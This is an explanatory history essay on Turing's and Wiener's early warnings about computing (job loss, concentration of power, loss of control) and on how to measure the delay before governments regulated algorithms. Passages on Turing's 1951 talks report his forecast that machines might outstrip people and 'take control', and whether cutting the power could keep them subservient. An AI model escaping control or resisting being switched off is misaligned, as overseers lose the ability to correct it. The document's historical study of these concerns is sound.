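# Early warnings about computers from Turing and Wiener, and the delay before governments regulated algorithms

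## Computers in the 1940s and how a delay in policy can be measured

The British mathematician Alan Turing and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener were among the first people to describe in public how thinking machines and automatic control might affect work, political power and human control over events. They began in the late 1940s, when hardly any computers existed. Governments took up the subject piecemeal, first holding hearings on automation, then passing laws on computer records and on decisions that computers make about people, and in the 2020s passing the first general laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The length of the delay depends heavily on which warning one starts from and which official act one stops at, though a common account treats the whole interval as decades of neglect.

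### The machines

For most of history, a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by following fixed rules. Commerce, government and research establishments employed many thousands of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. Electronic computers did the same work far faster than clerks or mechanical calculators because they used vacuum tubes, which switch currents on and off without moving parts. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the government's wartime cipher centre, began using Colossus, the first fully working electronic computer, in February 1944. The government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so the public first learned about electronic computers when ENIAC was unveiled in February 1946. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had built it for the US Army to calculate artillery tables.

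To give ENIAC a new task, operators had to reset plugs and switches, and a complete change could take days, according to the University of Manchester's history of the period. Stored-program computers solved this problem by keeping their instructions in the same electronic memory as their numbers, so a new task needed only new instructions.

A small machine at Manchester was the first to work this way. Its builders, the engineers Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn, wanted to test a new kind of memory, and colleagues called the result the Baby. It stored 32 "words" of 32 binary digits each, or 1,024 units, every one of them a 0 or a 1. In present-day coding that is room for about 128 characters of text. On 21 June 1948 it completed its first successful run, a search for the factors of a number. The run took about 52 minutes and some 3.5 million operations, by the account in ETHW's *Manchester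 University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*, a page of an engineering history wiki. That works out at a little over 1,100 operations a second. (Histories disagree on whether the program had 17 instructions or 25.)

In 1946, Sir Charles Darwin, director of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, suggested that one machine might be enough for all the country's problems. Commercial sales began in 1951. The electrical firm Ferranti delivered an engineered version of the Manchester machine in February, and the US Census Bureau accepted the first UNIVAC, an American machine for business and administration, in March. By 1953, about 60 stored-program computers were running worldwide, ETHW reports, and most were prototypes that were not for sale.

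Governments paid for most early computing. The US government supplied roughly three-quarters of the country's computing funds before 1960, and by 1950 it was spending $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Army paid for ENIAC and the Navy for Whirlwind, a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that began as part of a flight simulator. In Britain, a government radar laboratory in effect paid for the Manchester Baby. Four months after the Baby's first run, the Ministry of Supply ordered a version from Ferranti, based on a visit by the ministry's chief scientist. Private exceptions included J. Lyons & Co., a food and restaurant company that built its own computer in 1951 to help run the business.

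Officials knew about computers from the start, as owners and customers, but the machines they owned were mostly scientific equipment. ENIAC's first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Turing and his colleague Max Newman used the enlarged Manchester machine in 1949 to study prime numbers, and a physics student used it to trace light through lens designs. None of this work involved decisions about anyone's loan, job or benefits, so a rule on such decisions would have had nothing to apply to.

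### Feedback, algorithms, automation and learning

Wiener's ideas rest on feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. A household thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on if the room is colder than the chosen setting. When the room reaches that temperature, the thermostat switches the heating off. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it runs for the same two hours in January and in May. The thermostat works without supervision, but somebody still has to choose the setting, and the device will maintain that setting even if it is a foolish one.

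During the Second World War, Wiener helped to design an anti-aircraft gun. Bynum (2000) explains in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* that one part of the gun had to track a fast aeroplane, calculate where it would be, and pass the result to the part that fired. This work led to cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took the word from the Greek for the pilot of a ship.

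An algorithm is a definite procedure, such as long division, that turns inputs into a result. Mathematicians had used phrases such as "definite method" loosely until 1936, when Turing made the idea exact. He imagined a device that reads one square of a paper tape at a time. A finite table specifies, for each symbol and state, what the device writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing argued that some such device can work out anything a person can work out by following fixed rules. He also showed that a single "universal" device could do the work of any other by reading its table. A modern computer running a program is a practical version of this universal device. An algorithm does not need a computer, however. Turing modelled his device on a person calculating on squared paper, and a bank clerk who adds up points on a form and refuses every applicant below 50 is also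 following an algorithm. In the history of policy, though, the word nearly always refers to a procedure that a computer runs.

Automation is the replacement of human work, including routine judgement, by self-controlling machinery. In the automatic factory that Wiener foresaw, thermometers and gauges would send readings to a computer, which would control the motors and tools. Bynum points out in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that this threatened office workers as well as assembly-line workers, because the computer would take over the simpler judgements of clerks and accountants.

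A learning machine also changes its behaviour with experience, so its builder has not specified it in full. Suppose a programmer writes a lender's program to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income. The programmer can point to that rule. If the program instead uses the records of 10,000 past loans to adjust its own rule until it predicts well which borrowers repaid, the programmer has chosen the method of adjustment but may not know the resulting rule. Much of the later worry about both fairness and control starts from this difference.

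Learning by electronic computers was still a hope in 1948. The first simulations of neural networks, systems that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, ran at an MIT laboratory in 1954. When Turing forecast in 1950 that a learning machine would eventually pass for a person in conversation, he had in mind a machine with about a thousand million units of memory. Gonçalves (2024) observes in *Passed the Turing Test* that the main memory of the Manchester computer held on the order of a thousand. The machine an official could go and see in 1950 therefore had roughly a millionth of the memory Turing described.

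### Turing and Wiener

Turing (1912–1954) studied mathematics at Cambridge and was 24 when he published the paper on computation. During the war he became the leading scientific figure in the attack on Enigma, the German cipher machine, and was particularly responsible for reading U-boat messages. In 1945 he joined the National Physical Laboratory to design a computer. Progress was slow, and in 1948 he left for Manchester, where he wrote software for the Baby's successors and published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), his best-known paper on whether machines can think. The police arrested him in February 1952 over a sexual relationship with a man. He submitted to oestrogen injections to avoid prison, and he lost his access to secret work. He died of cyanide poisoning in 1954, most likely by suicide. His war record was still secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan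 Turing* counts this secrecy as a real handicap to him after 1945, because few people outside government could know what he had already done with machines.

Wiener (1894–1964) had no such trouble being noticed. The son of a Harvard professor of Slavic languages, he earned his first degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in philosophy at eighteen. He then went to Cambridge to study under the philosopher Bertrand Russell, but was drawn instead to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. He joined MIT in 1919 and stayed until his death. Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, ranks him among the most original mathematicians of the century, chiefly for his theory of Brownian motion (the random jostling of small particles) and his work on breaking complicated signals into simple waves. Wiener set out his new science in *Cybernetics* (1948) and discussed its social consequences two years later in *The Human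 Use of Human Beings*.

Neither man called himself an ethicist. The claim that Wiener was one in substance comes mainly from the American philosopher Terrell Bynum, who names him as the founder of computer ethics. Bynum argues that Wiener's books already covered unemployment, security and the responsibilities of engineers, and that they connected these topics to an account of a good human life and to explicit principles of justice. That is a fair description of the books, but Wiener is more like a forerunner than a founder, because the field had to rediscover his work. Bynum himself concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* that Wiener apparently did not think he was starting a branch of ethics. Nearly two decades passed before other scholars saw the problems he had predicted. When Walter Maner, a philosophy teacher in Virginia, proposed a field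 called "computer ethics" in 1976, he did not know of Wiener's work on it.

Bynum's short history of 2000 dates the founding of computer ethics to the early 1940s, during Wiener's work on an anti-aircraft gun, but elsewhere he prefers the late 1940s and early 1950s. The later date is more useful for measuring the delay in policy, since nobody could respond to ideas Wiener had not yet published. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, gives Wiener a smaller part, as an early voice on control, and otherwise focuses on professional codes and the privacy debates of the 1960s. He adds that nobody has yet written a detailed history of the field.

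Turing's place is less settled. Historians remember him mainly for the theory of computation and machine intelligence, and his motives look scientific rather than social. Gonçalves argues that Turing was more political, and that he was the only computer pioneer who saw that the machines were about to replace the human computers, most of them women, and who thought their "masters" should be just as liable to replacement. Turing did make these remarks, but calling him the only pioneer is too strong unless Wiener is excluded. Wiener warned in *Cybernetics* in 1948 that the new machines would devalue the human brain.

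### What to count

The lag is the number of years from a researcher's first stated warning to a given form of official attention to the same concern. Measuring it requires deciding which statement counts as the first warning and which act counts as official attention.

It is fairer to measure the delay from the date of a public lecture or publication than from when a warning was first thought of in private. Wiener wrote in 1948 that the social importance of the new machines had occurred to him long before the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. Turing discussed machine intelligence with colleagues during the war and circulated a typescript, now lost. Counting from these private thoughts would add several years to the delay and blame governments for ignoring ideas they had no way to read.

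At the other end, four kinds of official act are worth keeping apart.

| End point | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| First official hearing or inquiry | A legislature or government body takes evidence on the concern | A government funds or buys computers |
| First binding rule on computer records | A law limits what organisations may store about people on computers, or gives people rights over those records | A professional society adopts a code of conduct |
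| First binding rule on automated decisions | A law sets conditions on decisions about a person that a computer makes wholly or mainly | An older law happens to cover such decisions |
| First general law on AI | A statute covers AI as such, across many uses | A law covers a single use, such as driverless cars |

Excluding older laws is the most debatable entry. A ban on racial discrimination in lending binds the bank whether a clerk or a computer turns the applicant down. The philosopher James Moor wrote in 1985 of "policy vacuums", in which computers make new actions possible and no rule governs them. Where an older law already covers the action, there is no vacuum, or only a partial one. Counting only laws written with computers in mind therefore overstates how long people went without protection, but it does show when legislators decided that computers needed their own rules.

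"First" here means first anywhere, which gives the shortest possible lag. People in other countries may have waited much longer for a similar law, or may still be waiting. A statute can also take effect years after a parliament passes it. The date of passage is better for measuring political attention, though the date the law takes effect is what matters to someone with a complaint.

The warnings covered at least four concerns. The simplest is job loss, since machines may do people's work more cheaply and leave them without wages. The second is concentration of power, in which those who own or command the machines may gain wealth or political control at everyone else's expense. The third is unfair decisions about particular people, such as a refusal based on false records, a biased rule or reasons that nobody will explain. The fourth is loss of control, in which a machine pursues the goal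 it was given in ways that its makers did not foresee and perhaps cannot stop. This could happen even with well-meaning owners and careful operators, if the goal is badly chosen and the machine is capable enough to act on it.

The delay for each concern has its own start and end points. Unfair decisions became a practical problem only once organisations kept their files on computers, and Müller places the spread of such data processing in industry and public administration in the 1960s. The delay for that concern may well start with a later researcher than Turing or Wiener. The end point depends on which law addresses the concern. A law on computer records can help with unfair decisions and a little with power, but it can't help a machinist whose job has gone. Many years separate the earliest warning of any kind from the first general AI law, but the two may concern different problems.

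Delay is harder to measure for warnings about jobs, because a government that takes the threat of automation seriously may respond with retraining or more generous unemployment pay instead of regulating the machines. Of the four end points, only the hearing would show that it had acted.

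## What Turing said about the consequences of thinking machines, 1947 to 1952

Turing's remarks about what thinking machines would do to people fill only a few paragraphs across six lectures, papers and broadcasts. Most of the rest of these works is about how to build such machines or whether they are possible. He made the first of these remarks on 20 February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, an annotated edition of Turing's main papers, describes this as the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

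### Masters and servants, 1947

Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, so large calculations by hand would die out, although clerks would still do small ones. He divided the people who would work with the machine into "masters", who would plan its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards, repair it and collect data. Over time the machine would take over both groups' work. A device that followed curves, for example, could replace the "girls" who read values off graphs and punched them onto cards. The masters could be replaced too, because once a technique became routine, somebody could write a program for it.

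Turing thought some masters might refuse to let the machine steal their jobs. They would surround their work with mystery and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever someone made a dangerous suggestion. He called this obstruction by experts "a very real danger". He did not say how the clerks would earn a living afterwards. In the short run, he expected more work for able mathematicians, who would have to prepare problems that had been too big to attempt by hand. He forecast in the lecture that machines would take jobs, but showed little sign of regretting it.

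He also told the mathematicians that people would at first treat computers as slaves, giving them only tasks that the user fully understood. He wanted to go further, and suggested that a program able to alter its own instructions might eventually change beyond recognition and still produce useful results, like a pupil who had learned much from his master and added more by his own work.

### Teaching by pleasure and pain, 1948

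Later in 1947 Turing took leave from the laboratory to study whether a machine could learn from experience. He described the results in a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", which contains his most detailed account of teaching by reward and punishment. The machine has a table that lists every situation it can be in and what it does there. At the start the table has gaps, and training fills them in this way:

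1. When the machine reaches a gap, it chooses between two options at random and makes a tentative entry.
2. It follows that entry whenever the same situation comes up again.
3. If the teacher sends a "pain" signal, the machine erases all its tentative entries and has to choose again.
4. If the teacher sends a "pleasure" signal, all the tentative entries become permanent.

Turing had no electronic computer to run this on, so he worked through it on paper. He suggested writing tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink. A small example with five situations soon began repeating actions B and A, and continued until a pain signal broke the loop.

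Turing also trained a larger machine of this type, with an added memory, until it became a universal machine, able to carry out any program that fitted its memory. The method disappointed him. He left the pain signal on for a long time and watched thousands of outward actions until he could work out how the table fitted together. He then decided which entries he wanted, and punished or rewarded the machine until it had them. He admitted that no child learns this way. So in the one training experiment he completed, the teacher knew almost exactly what was going on inside the machine. His later statement that teachers would often not know this was a prediction about more complex machines.

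The report contains little about social consequences. Turing listed reasons why people deny that machines could be intelligent, starting with an unwillingness to accept that humanity could have intellectual rivals. He added that even those who accepted the possibility agreed that it would be very disagreeable. He also considered building an artificial person out of cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. It would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He dropped the plan because it seemed too slow and impractical, and proposed starting with a brain more or less without a body.

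### Why obedience is no guarantee, 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing gave a practical reason to prefer teaching a machine to programming it. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years to fill the thousand million digits of memory that he thought a machine might need to pass for a person. He expected it to be quicker to write a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educate it.

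Punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward would make it more likely to. Turing pointed out that this does not assume the machine has feelings. It is also a slow way to teach, because the number of signals limits how much information a teacher can convey with them. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed". Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel for giving orders in some language. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey these orders, and then teach mostly by giving orders.

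This scheme conflicts with the common assurance that computers do only what people tell them to do. The assurance goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. The physicist Douglas Hartree repeated her remark in a 1949 book on calculating machines. Turing noticed that Lovelace's sentence did not contain the word "only", which other people had added.

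In his reply, which he completed in a BBC talk the following year, Turing first conceded that a machine follows its instructions, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he argued that a person can give an order without knowing where it will lead. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the output for a number they had not tried. In this case, the programmer could at least have worked out the output from the program.

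Learning removes much of that advantage. The fixed part of a learning program determines only how rewards and punishments change the rest. The rules the machine ends up with depend on its lessons and, if it makes random choices, on luck. Turing compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it sets out how to make laws, while the laws keep changing. The teacher of such a machine, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still make rough predictions about its behaviour.

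The argument succeeds against the assurance because a machine can obey every instruction in its program and still do something that neither its programmer nor its teacher foresaw. Turing did not address how often such surprises would be harmful. He was answering people who doubted that a machine could be original, so he welcomed surprises. In the BBC talk he compared them to a pupil pleasing a teacher by doing something that nobody had explicitly taught.

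Turing and Hartree disagreed less than this history suggests. After quoting Lovelace, Hartree added that her remark did not rule out equipment that could "think for itself" or learn, and he called the question stimulating and exciting. Turing said he thoroughly agreed. They differed over whether it was reasonable to call computers brains. When Turing defended that description on the BBC in 1951, he told listeners that Hartree had already given a different view in the same series.

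Turing also replied in 1950 to what he called the "heads in the sand" objection. It held that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope they are impossible. He suspected that most people who thought about the subject felt this way, especially intellectuals, because they valued the power of thinking more highly than others did. He wrote that the objection did not need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps from the transmigration of souls. He was right that dread is no evidence about what machines can do, but he answered with a joke and did not address whether the consequences would be dreadful.

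### Machines in control, 1951

Turing returned to the consequences in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk from about 1951 for a discussion group, the '51 Society. He asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider what would follow. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand the machines and keep up with them. He also expected that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

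That is nearly the whole argument. Turing explained why machines might become more intelligent than people, but not how control would pass to them. They might seize it, or people might hand it over because the machines made better decisions, and a government would need to respond quite differently in the two cases. Turing borrowed Butler's forecast but did not mention that the inhabitants in the novel destroy their machines to prevent a takeover. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, gave a fuller account of machines surpassing people in 1965.

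The same talk includes a plan for educating a machine. A schoolmaster would teach it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, without knowing in detail how it worked. A mechanic would keep it running and, if he suspected a fault, could return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Turing divided the work to show that the machine had really learned, not for safety. A builder who chose the lessons himself could cheat by making them produce a structure he had designed in advance.

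On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast Turing's talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" He said that many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they disliked it, and that he could see why. A machine that thought might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing said that pigs or rats might also overtake humanity one day, but that nobody worried about this because the animals had not become much cleverer. The danger from machines was closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which he thought was near enough to cause anxiety. Speakers on this subject usually ended by reassuring their audience that no machine could ever imitate some particular human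 quality, but Turing said he could offer no such comfort.

Turing's remark about the power supply was a concession rather than a proposal for an off switch. He allowed that switching the machines off might keep them under control, but said that the humiliation would remain. He did not ask whether the switch would work against a machine more intelligent than its operators, or whether people would be willing to use it once they depended on the machine.

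Turing's timescale also gave nobody a reason to hurry. In the same talk he said that by the end of the century people would probably find it extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. Eight months later he told another BBC audience that if the questioners could ask whatever they liked, a machine would need at least 100 years to stand any chance of passing as a person.

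### Jefferson and the BBC discussion of January 1952

That second broadcast brought together Turing and Geoffrey Jefferson, who had recently retired as professor of neurosurgery at Manchester. The two had been arguing at a distance since June 1949, when Jefferson gave a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons. Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered in 1950 that if only inner feeling counts, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks. He said that in practice people judge by conversation, as in an oral examination, and proposed judging machines the same way. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that the opposition Turing met in 1949, including at two seminars on mind and machine in Manchester, led him to devise this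 test.

The mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite also took part in the 1952 discussion. The four men discussed whether machines could learn, recognise analogies or have appetites, and said almost nothing about society. When Turing mentioned that his own learning machine had needed a lot of teaching, Jefferson asked, "But who was learning, you or the machine?" Turing supposed that they both were. The question was fair, because Turing had needed to find out a lot about his paper machine before he could train it.

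Braithwaite suggested that a machine might need something like emotions to learn from experience in general. Turing replied that he did not intend to teach a machine to throw temperamental scenes, but that something similar would probably appear as a by-product of genuine teaching. He thought teachers would be more interested in curbing it than in encouraging it. Turing was clearly saying that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but the others did not pursue the point.

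Turing and Jefferson's most public disagreement, over what counts as thinking, was the one with the least bearing on policy. Governments don't have to decide that question, because a computer could put clerks out of work whether or not it felt anything.

### Irony, social criticism and the label "ethicist"

Turing may not have been entirely serious about some of this. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy thought Turing wrote the paper as propaganda, to persuade philosophers and scientists to take machine intelligence seriously.

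Gonçalves argues that the humour has a serious purpose, which is to mock the belief that humans stand above the rest of nature. He cites a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, in which Turing wrote that a thinking machine would be "another species of the thinking genus". In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves makes a more political claim. He interprets the remark about masters and servants as Turing's answer to Hartree, who had assured the public that computers would automate labour but not thought. On this reading, Turing feared that people in power would undermine intelligent machines to protect their position. Gonçalves places him close to the idea that society as a whole should own the wealth the machines create.

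In 1947, 1948, 1950 and about 1951, Turing said that educated people resisted the idea of intelligent machines because they had something to lose. He clearly enjoyed making this point, and almost certainly repeated it on purpose.

The political claim is weaker. Turing did not name Hartree in the 1947 lecture. The "masters" in it are the mathematicians who would write the programs, including Turing himself and probably some of his listeners, and nothing suggests that he was thinking of employers or ministers. His statement that the masters were "liable to get replaced" is a prediction and does not imply that fairness required it. He did not discuss who would own the machines or who should receive the wealth they produced in any of the six texts. On a plainer reading, he was teasing his colleagues while arguing for a line of research.

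Copeland calls the passages about machines in control "comic-strip stuff", but values them because they show how well Turing understood the potential of computers when the only existing ones were tiny. That description seems right for the closing lines about *Erewhon*, but it fits the BBC talk of May 1951 less well. In that talk, Turing gave a rough date for the danger, explained why it was more pressing than the possibility of rats superseding humans, and refused to reassure his listeners. He probably meant what he said, even if he did not expect anyone to act on it.

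Turing is better described as a forecaster than as an ethicist. He saw early that people might not understand a machine they had trained, and might lose control of it, but he proposed no rule, institution or safeguard and did not ask anyone to slow down. Near the end of the 1950 paper he even hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Wiener, by contrast, was already refusing to help the military and warning trade unionists about automation.

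### Who could have heard him

Only one of the six texts appeared in print during Turing's lifetime. Copeland traces where each of the others first appeared.

| Text | First audience | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture on the ACE, February 1947 | London Mathematical Society | 1986 |
| "Intelligent Machinery", 1948 | National Physical Laboratory | 1968 |
| "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", 1950 | Readers of *Mind*, a philosophy journal | 1950 |
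| "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", about 1951 | The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester | 1959 |
| "Can Digital Computers Think?", May 1951 | BBC radio listeners | 1999 |
| "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", January 1952 | BBC radio listeners | 1999 |

Few policymakers can have known about the 1947 lecture, so they could hardly have ignored it. The 1948 report did reach one senior official, Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director, who called it a "schoolboy's essay" and judged it unsuitable for publication. However, he was assessing it as a research report, and only a sentence or two of it could be read as a warning.

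Turing's broadcasts could reach a large audience without being published. The BBC aired his May 1951 talk again in July and broadcast the 1952 discussion twice. A minister or civil servant with a radio could have heard Turing say that machines might become more intelligent than people. But the text of the May talk wasn't published until 1999, so anyone who missed it had nothing to consult before then. The *Erewhon* passage became available sooner, when Turing's mother, Sara, included the '51 Society talk in her 1959 biography of him.

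Turing's statements therefore give two starting dates for measuring the delay in policy. He made his forecast about jobs in February 1947, although his audience was mathematicians and the forecast concerned their own profession. His first securely dated public statement about losing control to machines is the broadcast of 15 May 1951. It gave officials little to act on, because Turing spent only a few sentences on a danger that might be centuries away and did not ask the government to do anything.

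## Wiener's refusal and his warnings about automation, 1946 to 1954

Wiener's warnings grew out of his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. By 1940 aeroplanes flew at a considerable fraction of the speed of an anti-aircraft shell, so gunners had to aim at the point where the plane and the shell would meet. The older methods of aiming were too slow to find that point.

### From gun control to the automatic factory

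The simplest way to predict a plane's path is to extend its present course in a straight line. As Wiener explained in *Cybernetics* (1948), this works until the first shell bursts and the pilot starts to zigzag. A pilot who could turn freely would be very hard to hit, but too sharp a turn could make him black out or break up the plane, the controls took time to change its course, and men under fire tended to fall back on their training. A plane's recent path therefore gave some information about where it would go next.

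Wiener looked for a mathematical operation that would estimate the future position from the recorded path, and that a real device could carry out. The simplest way to compare such operations is by their mean square error, which is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. The best operation has the smallest error. Wiener tried some candidates on the differential analyser, a mechanical calculating machine designed by the engineer Vannevar Bush, and then developed the theory with another engineer, Julian Bigelow.

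In most of these systems a person still pointed the gun, so the designers also needed a mathematical description of the person. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that people control their movements largely by feedback. When someone reaches for a pencil, the eyes and muscles sense how far the hand still has to go, and that distance guides the next part of the movement. Feedback that is too strong makes a machine overshoot. A ship's rudder, for example, may swing too far one way, then further the other way, until the steering breaks down. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients moved like this. He told them about purpose tremor, a condition often linked to injury of the cerebellum, in which a patient who reaches for something overshoots it and the hand swings uncontrollably. Wiener took this as strong support for the idea that the same principle operates in machines and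 nervous systems.

This was the second time Wiener had worked on a machine meant to take over a human function. In the summer of 1940 he had sent Bush, who headed the government's new committee on weapons research, a plan for a fast computer. The computer would use electronic tubes, binary arithmetic and erasable storage, and would run without human intervention from the entry of data to the final result. The plan had too low a priority for work to begin at once.

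In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener wrote that he had also told Bush in 1940 that the automatic factory was coming. If so, Bush was probably the first official to hear the forecast. But Wiener made this claim fourteen years later, and the plan's requirements, as he listed them in 1948, all concern the design of the computer. This evidence is too weak to date the start of the policy delay to 1940.

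A gun predictor takes readings from the outside world, calculates, and moves something heavy. The automatic factory would work the same way, with feedback from the results, and Wiener thought most of its parts already existed. On a car assembly line, for example, workers could leave smooth metal lugs on each frame as reference points. A photoelectric device would guide the drill towards spots of paint near a lug, and the drill would then move against the lug to find its exact position.

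Wiener did not consider cost a serious obstacle to factory automation. The largest scientific computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mainly because almost every one was a new design. He estimated that a smaller machine for factory control, made in moderate numbers, would cost a few thousand dollars. Programming it would require a highly skilled specialist, but a factory would need most of that work only once.

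Others had similar ideas. In *Forces of Production*, his history of industrial automation, Noble cites a 1946 *Fortune* article that praised the new control devices. The article also warned that a single error could set off a chain of failures, and that the control panels mystified their own operators. Wiener's contribution was to connect these devices with the computer and to ask what would happen to the workers.

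### "A Scientist Rebels"

Probably in late 1946, a research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his answer in January 1947.

In his letter *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) refused to send a company a paper it had requested, though he noted that the paper belonged to the government and the company could ask for it there. He refused because of what the government had done with earlier research. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he argued, scientists could no longer assume that handing over information was innocent, because spreading knowledge of a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use it. In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were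 least inclined to trust. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He was also drawing other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves how to answer similar requests.

Some of this was overstated, since an army can also fire a guided missile at a bomber, as it would the guns Wiener worked on during the war. The refusal also withheld little, because Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper with enough effort and that his protest was a formality. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column for the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. He thought some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but argued more consistently.

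Albert Einstein admired Wiener's position. Most of Wiener's scientific colleagues were offended or embarrassed and treated him as an eccentric, according to the historian Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. They still respected his mathematics. In the letter, Wiener wrote about military power rather than jobs, and he appealed to scientists' consciences rather than calling for a law. He soon took the same approach to industry.

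### Why machines would drive down wages

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he wrote in 1947, Wiener argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. An American labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computers to devalue the human brain in the same way, at least for simple, routine decisions. In the later book he extended this prediction to most of a plant's accounts and some of its correspondence.

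He then compared the machines to slaves. An owner pays to buy and maintain a slave or a machine, but pays neither a wage. Wiener argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the terms of slave labour, and that the same is true of anyone who competes with these machines.

If a machine can do everything a clerk does for 40 cents an hour, including its purchase price and repairs, the employer has no reason to pay a clerk more than that, whatever the clerk's rent and food cost. If a better machine does the work for 10 cents, the most the clerk can ask for falls to 10 cents. Long before the wage drops that far, the clerk can no longer live on it and has to leave the job. This can happen without anyone treating the clerk cruelly, and Wiener noted that mechanical slavery does not involve the demoralising effects of human cruelty.

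Wiener concluded that after this second industrial revolution, the average person "of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some extent survived the first.

The argument is sound for any job that a machine can do completely, but the conclusion about the average person also requires that people who lose their jobs can't find other work that machines do badly or expensively. After the steam shovel arrived, a labourer could look for a job that needed eyes and some judgement. Wiener argued that computers would take over many of those jobs too. But he could not see such machines in the corner grocery or garage, and he thought the size of the fields, the variety of crops and the weather partly protected farm labourers. He did not estimate how many people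 this kind of work could employ, and his conclusion depends on that number. Bailey points out in *Were the Luddites Right?* that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not follow.

Wiener did not want to ban automatic machines. He wrote that he did not know whether freeing humanity from menial work would be good. He objected to judging the machines only by how much money they saved. He called for a society based on values other than buying and selling. He thought that reaching it would take planning and struggle, but he did not describe its institutions.

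### The unions and Walter Reuther

By 1947 Wiener had taken his warning to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American industrial unions. They gave him an intelligent and sympathetic hearing, but neither he nor they could take the matter further. They told him that union officials knew a great deal about shop-floor disputes, wages and working conditions, but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of labour. Wiener had formed the same opinion in the United States and England. He attributed the officials' lack of preparation to their careers, which took them from one demanding job to another and left no time for wider training.

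Wiener tried again on 13 August 1949, when he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. A large industrial company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. On technical grounds, he would have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer, connected to instruments and motors and suitable for mass production. But he believed that it would lead to factories without employees, and that under existing management the resulting unemployment could "only be disastrous". He turned the company down before writing to Reuther.

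Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. If a war broke out and factories had to replace workers who had joined the forces, large-scale unemployment might come within two years. He asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to develop a policy on it, and suggested two. The union could get ahead of the corporations by helping to produce the machines, with the profits going to an organisation that served labour. Or, if Reuther thought it best, they could try to suppress the ideas completely. Wiener promised to support either policy without payment. He also offered to explain his technical and social ideas further and to send the relevant chapters of his next book.

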